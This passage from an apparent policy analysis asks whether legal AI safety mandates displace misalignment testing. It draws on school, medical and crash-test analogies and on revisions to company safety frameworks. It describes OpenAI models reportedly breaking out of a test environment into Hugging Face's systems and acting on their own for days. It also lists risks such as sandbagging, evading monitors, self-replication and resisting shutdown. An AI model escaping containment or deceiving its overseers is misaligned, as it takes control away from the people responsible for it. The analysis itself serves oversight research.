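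The mandates in Europe and the three US states cover loss of control as well as misuse, so in effect they set a floor on y too. Suppose a law requires 8 misuse tests and 5 misalignment tests, with b back at 10. The developer still cuts its misalignment tests from 6.67 to 6, because 6 is above the legal minimum. The law would have to require at least 6.67 misalignment tests to prevent displacement entirely, and a low floor prevents only very deep cuts.

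The example leaves out test quality. A developer could meet a floor of 8 with easy-to-build multiple-choice quizzes and keep its best engineers on misalignment. The mandate would then displace less misalignment work, but the public would also benefit less from it.

### What determines k in an AI company

Competition for computing power and skilled engineers raises k. The short time before a release raises it further, because a company can't hire and train specialists in a few weeks.

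Shared tools and methods lower k. Software that runs thousands of simulated tasks and stores the transcripts works equally well for hacking tests and sabotage tests. Methods for detecting sandbagging are also useful for both. A mandate might also lead the company to build tools that it would never have built for misalignment work alone.

k probably differs between autonomy and misalignment. Hacking exercises also partly test autonomy, so a required minimum of cyber testing might leave k near zero or negative for autonomy but higher for misalignment.

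The value of k also depends on how long the company has to adjust. A month before a release, the company's staff and chips are roughly fixed. Over a year or two, a company with enough money can build a second team, and k should fall. On this reasoning, displacement would be worst soon after a mandate begins and then fade, although the British evidence on doctors shows the opposite pattern.

### Safety problems that leaders can and can't see

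In the multitask model, a mandate displaces misalignment testing by drawing resources away from it. A mandate could also do harm without reducing the misalignment budget, if the argument in Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is right. Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot.

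Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a model, or let others release one, while a problem they understand looks unsolved, but may well release it with problems they don't understand. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

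The post gives no examples, but in a reply to a reader Dai names helping terrorists build biological weapons as a visible problem, which seems to match the worry about misuse mandates. But another example is a model that openly states a desire to cause human extinction, which would be a sign of misalignment. The hidden problems in a follow-up post, Wei Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), are largely philosophical or strategic. They include the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints, which no developer could put in a system card. A tendency to deceive testers falls between these extremes, because most AI researchers understand the problem but a minister or a board member may not.

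Readers of the post objected most often to the idea that visible problems stop releases. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another, replying to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that leaders can already see the alignment problem and ignore it because waiting is too expensive. If these critics are right, solving a visible problem doesn't bring the release forward, because the company was going to release anyway. Wei Dai responds by restating the argument in terms of whichever problems do delay releases. This keeps the argument valid, but it then applies to fewer problems.

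Another reply supported the conclusion with a different argument, that fixes for visible problems often make hidden ones worse. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The usual concern is that a model can learn to give answers that look good to the raters, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect.

The best objection, in my view, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose position the post summarises.

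Solving a less visible problem sometimes requires working on a visible one first. Researchers who learn to align today's models, for example, gain skills they will need for much more capable ones. This amounts to a claim that k is negative in the worked example. Another reader suspected that many hidden problems are neglected for good reason, and that drawing talent toward them would take it from urgent work.

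A legal mandate could widen or narrow the gap between visible and hidden problems, because it changes which problems can delay a release. A law that required only weapons tests would widen the gap. Executives could treat a pass as permission to release the model, and officials reassured by the result would have less reason to ask about other problems. The US federal programme carries this risk because it measures only hacking ability.

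The four mandates probably narrow the gap overall, because they name loss of control and so force boards and lawyers to deal with it. They help autonomy testing more than misalignment testing, which has no agreed score. California's duty to report certain kinds of deception helps correct this, since it brings misalignment to officials' attention without relying on an agreed test. If the EU Code's 20 business days of testing delay a release, the misalignment team also gains time to work, which is the reverse of what Dai fears.

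### School tests and the subjects they left out

The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), signed in January 2002, required American schools to test pupils every year and report whether they were making adequate progress. Progress was judged in maths and reading. Critics predicted, much as opponents of test-based pay had, that schools would neglect other subjects.

NCLB applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. In *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) instead compared states that already had similar systems, where the law changed little, with the other states, where it changed a great deal. They measured how far each group departed from its earlier trend and treated the difference between the groups as the law's effect. Their figures on teaching time come from about 27,000 responses to national teacher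 surveys between 1994 and 2008.

By 2008, NCLB had raised the share of core teaching time that went to maths and reading by 3.6 percentage points, or roughly 45 minutes a week. Science lost 1.7 points and social studies lost 1.9, and total teaching time in the core subjects did not measurably change. Science and social studies had each started with only about 13% of the time, so each lost roughly a seventh of its share. The estimate for science is less certain than the one for social studies.

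This happened even though, by Dee and colleagues' estimate, NCLB also raised annual spending by about $570 per pupil, or nearly 7% of the earlier average. Schools paid teachers more and employed more teachers with advanced degrees, but the school day stayed the same length. A growing budget therefore protects work that isn't checked only if money can buy more of what is scarce.

Surveys without a comparison group suggest a much larger shift. In a survey by the Center on Education Policy (2008), a research group, 44% of school districts reported adding time for reading or maths while cutting other subjects or activities, including art, lunch and break time. Districts that reported an increase put it at 141 minutes a week on average. This is higher than the 45-minute estimate partly because Dee and colleagues count only the change beyond what happened in states with earlier systems. But districts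 were also recalling how a controversial law had affected them, and such recollections can be exaggerated. The same caution applies to AI company staff who say that compliance work has pushed out research.

Less time for a subject did not clearly mean less learning. In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014) compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states applied the law differently. Pressure made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and shifted time toward specialist teachers in the subjects that counted under the law. Its effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their achievement in reading, maths and science were positive or neutral. Science may have benefited because pupils who read better can learn more from a science textbook, which would make reading and science complements.

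All the schools in this comparison were subject to NCLB, so the result shows the effect of extra pressure and could miss effects that the law had on every school. It also doesn't cover social studies, where the loss of time was clearest.

### Doctors' pay and unrewarded care

In April 2004 the UK began linking up to 25% of family doctors' income to published quality targets through the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, examined whether doctors then neglected care that the scheme did not reward. They used the records of 148 English practices to follow 42 measures of good care. The scheme paid for 23 of these, including several on recording whether patients smoked, but not for the other 19, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure.

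The researchers projected each measure forward from its trend before the scheme and compared the projection with what doctors did. In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid measures exceeded their projections, and unpaid care as a whole stayed on trend. By the third year, unpaid care had fallen below trend. The shortfall was 5.6% for tests and checks, where seven of the nine measures were significantly below their projections. Unpaid prescribing was also below trend overall, though results varied widely between measures.

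Unpaid care still improved over the period, but by less than expected from the earlier trend. Displacement would look the same in a growing field such as AI safety.

The finding depends heavily on the projections, because the scheme started everywhere at once and left no comparison group. Care was improving quickly before 2004, and such a trend can't continue forever. Six of the 23 paid measures were significantly below their projections by the third year, which suggests that some projections were too optimistic. But Doran and colleagues found that paid care as a whole was still above its projections that year while unpaid care was below, and optimistic projections alone wouldn't obviously explain that difference.

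Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. The typical unpaid measure was on trend after one year and 1.9 percentage points below trend after three. All of this evidence on unpaid care comes from the study by Doran and colleagues, so the review does not confirm it independently. Ho and colleagues nevertheless think that crowding out probably went further than the 19 measures show, partly because many practice staff told interviewers that they gave less attention to unpaid care.

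The review also found benefits outside the scheme's targets, or "halo effects". Doctors paid to record risk factors or give advice on stopping smoking for one group of patients sometimes did the same for groups the payments didn't cover. These benefits appeared when the unpaid work was the same activity with different patients. A misuse mandate might therefore improve tests for types of misuse that the law doesn't mention. The evidence gives less reason to expect a benefit for sabotage tests, which are a different activity.

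The review also raises a concern about what happens when a mandate ends. Three years after the scheme stopped paying for a measure, recorded care was typically 12.8 points lower than expected. Poorer record-keeping probably explains some of this drop, but Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may also have weakened doctors' own motivation. If AI companies came to see misuse testing as a legal chore, a later repeal could leave them doing less of it than they did voluntarily before the mandate.

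### Crash tests and factory pollution

Car manufacturers are a closer match for AI developers than schools and doctors' surgeries, which are public services, because they too are companies with products to sell. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had its top rating for protecting the driver. Only one did well enough to earn the top rating for protecting the passenger.

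Some manufacturers had evidently reinforced the side that the institute tested and left the other side weaker. The passenger side may have been no worse than it would have been without the driver-side test, so this isn't necessarily displacement. But it shows that companies may fail to extend a safety improvement even when the untested problem is almost identical to the tested one. The institute then began rating passenger protection and made it a condition of its highest award, and manufacturers improved that side too. The tests had no legal force, so a rating that customers care about can apparently change what companies do without a mandate.

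The economist Matthew Gibson found something closer to true displacement in American factories. Those that came under stricter limits on air pollution released more pollution into water. This happens partly for a physical reason, since a filter that captures a pollutant leaves the plant with waste to dispose of. Nothing similar links the two kinds of AI testing. A weapons test uses staff time, but it doesn't create a misalignment problem that the company must put somewhere else.

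### How far these cases apply to AI testing

The fixed school day is the most useful parallel, because AI developers also have plenty of money and little time before a release. But a developer has more options than a school, since it can run many tests at once, start on early versions of a model while training continues, or postpone the release. If a developer does less misalignment testing because time is short, its choice of release date is partly responsible.

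British doctors had up to a quarter of their income at stake, while the fines in California and the EU are much smaller relative to a large developer's revenue. If fines were the only incentive, AI laws should distort effort less than the doctors' scheme did. But a delayed or withdrawn model could cost a developer far more than a fine, so the strongest pressure may come from the federal cyber tests, even though they are formally voluntary.

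The school and medical schemes also attached rewards or penalties to numbers, whereas the state AI laws mostly require developers to publish a plan and follow it. Developers may respond with more paperwork and little change in either kind of testing. The doctors' scheme gives some reason to expect this, because Ho and colleagues believe part of the improvement was only better recording. They cite evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year.

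The most important difference is that the school and medical findings concern work that the targets left out, while the AI mandates include loss of control. Autonomy, which developers can score, is therefore better compared to the crash tests run after the institute added the passenger side. Misalignment is more like the unmeasured part of a teacher's job.

The medical evidence also suggests that displacement can take time to appear. Unpaid care was on trend after one year but below it after three. California's law has applied for only 11 months, and EU enforcement began even more recently. If misalignment testing looks healthy at the end of 2026, that will be only weak evidence that it will remain healthy.

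If developers behaved as American schools did, misalignment testing would be about a seventh smaller than otherwise. This is a rough guide to scale, not a forecast. An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and the same laws apply to most of them at about the same time. By contrast, Dee and colleagues could compare dozens of states, and Doran and colleagues had records from 148 practices.

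## What company safety frameworks commit to test

The leading AI developers set firmer thresholds for misuse than for misalignment, and they did so before any law required them to have a safety framework. In April 2025, months before the first legal requirement took effect, OpenAI took long-range autonomy and self-replication off its list of risks with formal thresholds. Since the laws took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have included loss of control in new documents written for regulators. Over the same period, some companies have loosened or dropped specific promises about misalignment.

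A company may test extensively for a risk without setting a threshold for it, but then no test result obliges the company to act.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets thresholds for three kinds of risk, which it calls "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

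A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

Reaching High has different consequences in each category. For biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release. For self-improvement, it only has to tighten security. Cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about that requirement.

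Five other risks are "Research Categories":

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** deliberately underperforming on safety tests.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** for instance by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code.
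- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone create these weapons.

For these, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The framework lists possible responses, such as moving self-replication to the tracked list, but sets no thresholds.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had a category called "Model Autonomy" that combined self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. Version 2 kept only self-improvement as a tracked risk. OpenAI explained that it did not yet understand well enough how the other two would cause harm.

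One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. This criterion favours misuse and AI research skills, which developers can score, over deception, which they struggle to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, in which effort shifts from unmeasured tasks to measured ones, can therefore arise inside a company without any pressure from a regulator.

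OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological weapons, a misuse risk, on the research list and removed persuasion from the framework, so it did not simply favour misuse over misalignment. It said it would address persuasion through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the research categories but warned that a model might undermine safeguards without anyone noticing. It also said the revision had fixed a "deeply confused" approach to misuse.

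No legal duty can have required these changes, because they came before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The EU's Act had already passed, so OpenAI may have been preparing for it. But the Code of Practice that followed gave loss of control the same status as weapons and cyber risks, so a company anticipating that Code would have had little reason to remove autonomy from its tracked list.

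### Thresholds at the other four companies

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, include misuse levels for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and a separate level for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, also described two levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to undermine human control. DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at the first level and was still researching what to do at the second. It set these misalignment thresholds before any law required it to, although it based them on what a model could do.

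Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, weakened the threshold for the first AI research level. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the old and new wording. Under version 2.0, a model reached that level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and the words "can or", so a model must already have accelerated research to reach the level. This gives less warning than a threshold based on what the model could do.

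Anthropic has two relevant documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written for regulators. The Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for four categories, including "Sabotage and Loss of Control". The second loss-of-control tier depends on a capability, automated AI research, so a test for deception alone would not show that a model had reached it. Anthropic described its tiers for harmful manipulation as "nascent" when it introduced them in March 2026.

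According to its changelog, Anthropic revised all the tiers in March 2026, then revised the automated research tier again in June and July. Zhu reports that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document from its website. Outsiders can read Anthropic's description of each change but can't compare the texts to see whether the tier became harder to reach.

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It defined its "high" threshold by how much a model would help cause a catastrophic outcome in those areas, and Meta promised not to release a model that crossed it. In April 2026, Meta changed the response from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The practical difference may be small, because Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk to moderate under the earlier version.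 Still, the change loosened a commitment on misuse, so loosening isn't confined to misalignment.

xAI had the most unusual misalignment threshold. Its December 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. This was an undemanding standard, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Still, it measured propensity, it was a number, and failing it had a consequence. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a general statement about applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it identifies. The new wording resembles the EU Code's language. xAI published no explanation of the change.

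In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they oversee decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research.

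Loss of control was one of the weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues called companies' measures for it "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies typically described research directions instead of measures they would take. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on set categories such as CBRN and cyber. These findings came before California's law took effect and only four months after the EU's duties began, and they cover frameworks that companies had mostly designed earlier.

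The scoring measures whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could do far more testing than its score suggests, or less. The benchmark is also demanding for a young field, so the low total scores are less informative than the differences in scores between risks.

### Revisions before and after the laws

For a September 2026 study of how the frameworks changed over time, Zhu collected 43 versions from the twelve companies, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each commitment in the earlier version had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would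 follow from a result.

The table gives Zhu's counts for the main revisions traced at the five companies. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere. The last column shows which duties applied when each revision appeared, even if enforcement had not begun.

| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | None |
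| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | None |
| xAI draft to first full version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | EU |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | EU |
| xAI August to December version | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | EU |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | EU, California |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | EU, California |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | EU, California |
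| xAI December to June version | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | EU, California |

Companies were loosening their commitments well before they had legal duties. In April 2025, OpenAI materially changed 32 existing commitments and weakened 30 of them. For example, it had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but made that access discretionary. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and promised instead to "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime.

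The record after the laws is mixed. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 of the 60 existing commitments that it materially changed, almost the same share as OpenAI in 2025. Meta and DeepMind strengthened more than they weakened in April 2026. Across all twelve pairs, including some from Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, weakening made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before California's law took effect and 72% afterwards. There are too few revisions for this small fall to show that the law helped, but there is also no sign that it made companies weaken their commitments faster.

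Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is the most important retreat because it removed a promise to pause training if a new model needed security measures the company didn't yet have. Anthropic now commits to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company said it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. This explanation suggests that competition led to the change, and a pause protects against misuse as much as misalignment.

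Zhu's coding also somewhat overstates the retreat, because it counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the overall share counted as weakened from 75% to 70%. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu settled disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. But every row includes the passages from both versions, so readers can check the judgments.

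A more serious limit for the question of displacement is that Zhu doesn't sort commitments by type of risk. The categories are matters such as test methods, outside testing and security, so a promise to test for bioweapons and a promise to test for sabotage fall under the same heading. The 57 additions in Meta's framework could include a lot about loss of control or very little. The counts show whether companies promised less overall, but only individual examples can show what happened to commitments to test for misalignment.

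Those examples are easy to miss. In the eight pairs of versions where the company published some account of the revision, 64% of material changes were "silent" by Zhu's strict standard, meaning that the account left out which commitment had changed or in which direction. By a looser standard, where mentioning the general topic is enough, 30% were silent. When DeepMind dropped the doubling example from its AI research level, it announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions.

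Under the strict standard, companies left 70% of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Under the looser standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the right general topic about equally often in both cases, but were less clear about the direction of the change when they weakened a commitment. An outsider trying to detect displacement from changelogs alone would probably underestimate it.

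California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog. Zhu argues that companies should go further and list every material change with its direction. Anthropic comes close to this for most revisions by publishing a marked-up copy, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### New documents written for regulators

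OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the clearest case of a law adding loss of control to a company's commitments. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's law and the EU's Code. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with California's list of crimes.

The document has three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

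OpenAI says its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", except for risks related to self-improvement. It does not qualify its tiers for cyber and biological risks this way. The upper levels of those tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds from the Preparedness Framework, which had no equivalent for most of the loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before it.

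The loss-of-control tiers also measure only capability. The second tier depends on whether a model can evade its monitors, which a tester can check by instructing it to try. A model that tried unprompted but often failed might not reach the tier, though it would be more worrying in some ways than one that succeeded only when instructed. OpenAI's document lists misalignment and deception as sources of risk. Its general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk could cover such a model, but the company would judge whether the risk is acceptable.

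OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But the new document is the one OpenAI names as its framework under California's law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the promise wasn't legally binding. California could reply that the new document describes the two frameworks as "together" setting out OpenAI's practices. This matters because the promise at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is in the Preparedness Framework.

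### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, and it completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

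OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse when a model is rated High for cyber capability. It also calls for safeguards "against misalignment" if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. A model with strong hacking skills might get past the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group argued that this broke SB 53, which had made companies' own frameworks enforceable a month earlier (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

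OpenAI argued that the disputed requirement did not apply. It read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. OpenAI did not claim to have safeguards that would meet the requirement. The system card says the company had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but reviewed the activity only after it happened. This could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report for internal use.

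The text partly supports both sides. The column listing required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which supports the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But the column explaining the risk uses the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which makes OpenAI's account of what it meant plausible. Still, readers would normally look for conditions in the column that lists the requirements.

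Another problem with OpenAI's reading is that the entry for long-range autonomy already lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response when a model is also High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement depended on the same combination, it would add little beyond making that response definite.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it makes the misalignment safeguards depend on a capability that the company couldn't measure well. According to the system card, OpenAI had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

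Other results in the system card were mixed. US government testers at CAISI saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and that it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Neither result shows whether the model could carry out a severe attack entirely on its own.

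OpenAI handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. For hacking, it assumed the model was dangerous because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a demonstration, along with its experts' judgment, as enough to avoid the extra safeguards. OpenAI said its cyber work had "focused primarily on misuse risks", which it considered the most immediate. Misuse did receive more attention than misalignment here. But the relevant categories dated from April 2025, and critics used the law to try to enforce the misalignment promise.

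California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the legal question remained open. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires companies to follow plans they choose themselves.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had operated independently for days. Johnston said this clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's February defence would be much harder to make for these models, though the breach doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

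Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin and Johnston thought they had. Johnston acknowledged that the breach might not have shown that the models met one version of the threshold, which requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels." OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

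OpenAI had also found weaknesses in its own testing for autonomy. In July, it described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that another model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all the model's independent work for signs of misalignment. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release, and said the company now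 required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said OpenAI needed to go beyond its current framework and would revise it.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. By the time OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, which goes further than the after-the-fact monitoring it relied on in February. OpenAI attributed the wider changes to the Hugging Face breach, Astra's capabilities and rapid progress in its research, and didn't cite SB 53 as a reason.

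### Firmer promises or fewer of them

SB 53 could strengthen misalignment commitments by making them enforceable, or it could lead companies to write fewer and vaguer ones to avoid penalties. The revisions contain some evidence for both.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the first possibility. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored a complaint about its Preparedness Framework and faced only some bad publicity. By February it had to defend its conduct as legal. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given loss of control its own tiers in documents they wrote for regulators. The Code requires such tiers, and OpenAI borrowed the Code's wording, so it is hard to attribute the tiers to anything else. No company is publicly known to have been penalized for breaking a misalignment promise, so the legal threat remains untested.

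xAI's revision is the best evidence for the second possibility. The company removed a numerical limit on dishonesty six months after breaking it became a potential legal violation, and put nothing as specific in its place. OpenAI also responded to the February complaint by saying that it would write the narrower reading into its framework. Both changes would reduce legal exposure. But xAI gave no reason, and OpenAI may have been describing what it had always intended.

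Legal risk is a weaker explanation for the broader retreat. OpenAI and Anthropic made many similar changes before they had binding duties, and Anthropic attributed its 2026 retreat to the difficulty of acting alone. Companies have also loosened misuse commitments, as Meta did with its rule against releasing high-risk models. If weapons and cyber requirements were displacing misalignment testing, misuse commitments should have weakened less. Zhu's counts aren't enough to test this across all the companies, but the individual examples don't show that pattern.

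The most recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that a company can improve its testing without making a firmer written commitment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes alignment testing among the steps for using a model internally. But version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the latest version in Zhu's September collection, still has long-range autonomy on its research list. Until OpenAI writes the newer tests into its legal framework, it could drop them more easily than its cyber thresholds.

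## What system cards and risk reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish more about misalignment now than they did before any law required them to test for it. At OpenAI and Google, misalignment also seems to have grown as a share of the safety testing they describe. At Anthropic, it was already the largest part of the system card by autumn 2025. If mandates were displacing misalignment testing, its coverage in these documents would probably shrink, and so far it has not.

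### Flagship models in three periods

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break Google's promises to governments, including one made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published one. An AI governance expert called the eventual card "meager". Fortune also reported that OpenAI was not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider a frontier model. If Google's account is right, it had run tests without publishing them, so a test's absence from a card doesn't prove that the company didn't run it.

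Anthropic was publishing much more at the time. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, contained the company's first detailed alignment assessment and also covered weapons thoroughly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ten biology tests for Opus 4, which take up 16 pages. They include an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons, a test of evading DNA-order screening, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) by Deloitte. The institute rated Anthropic's account of its tests as highly detailed and Google's account for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no such tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 included outside tests of autonomy by METR and of deception by Apollo Research.

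The EU's requirements took effect in August 2025. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that autumn, had 147 pages, including 65 on alignment, 25 on the weapons and autonomy tests required by Anthropic's own safety framework, and 14 on hacking. Anthropic (2025) also published a pilot risk report on sabotage, which focused on Claude Opus 4 because the company had studied that model especially closely.

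Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gave more information than the company's earlier cards. A separate report on the model covered four areas of risk and described an exploratory approach to misalignment. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry, and the model's card included OpenAI's own tests for deception.

The table shows what stands out in one major card or report from each company in each period. The companies organise their reports differently, so the entries use different measures and are better for following one company over time than for ranking the three.

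| Company | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: ten biology tests, first detailed alignment assessment | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 65 pages on alignment, 25 on weapons and autonomy, 14 on cyber | Claude Mythos 5.2: biology, cyber, autonomy and an update on alignment risk, with a METR test of AI research skill |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: no card at release | Gemini 3 Pro: four areas of risk, exploratory approach to misalignment | Gemini 4 Argon: 42 pages on misuse, at least 30 on loss of control |
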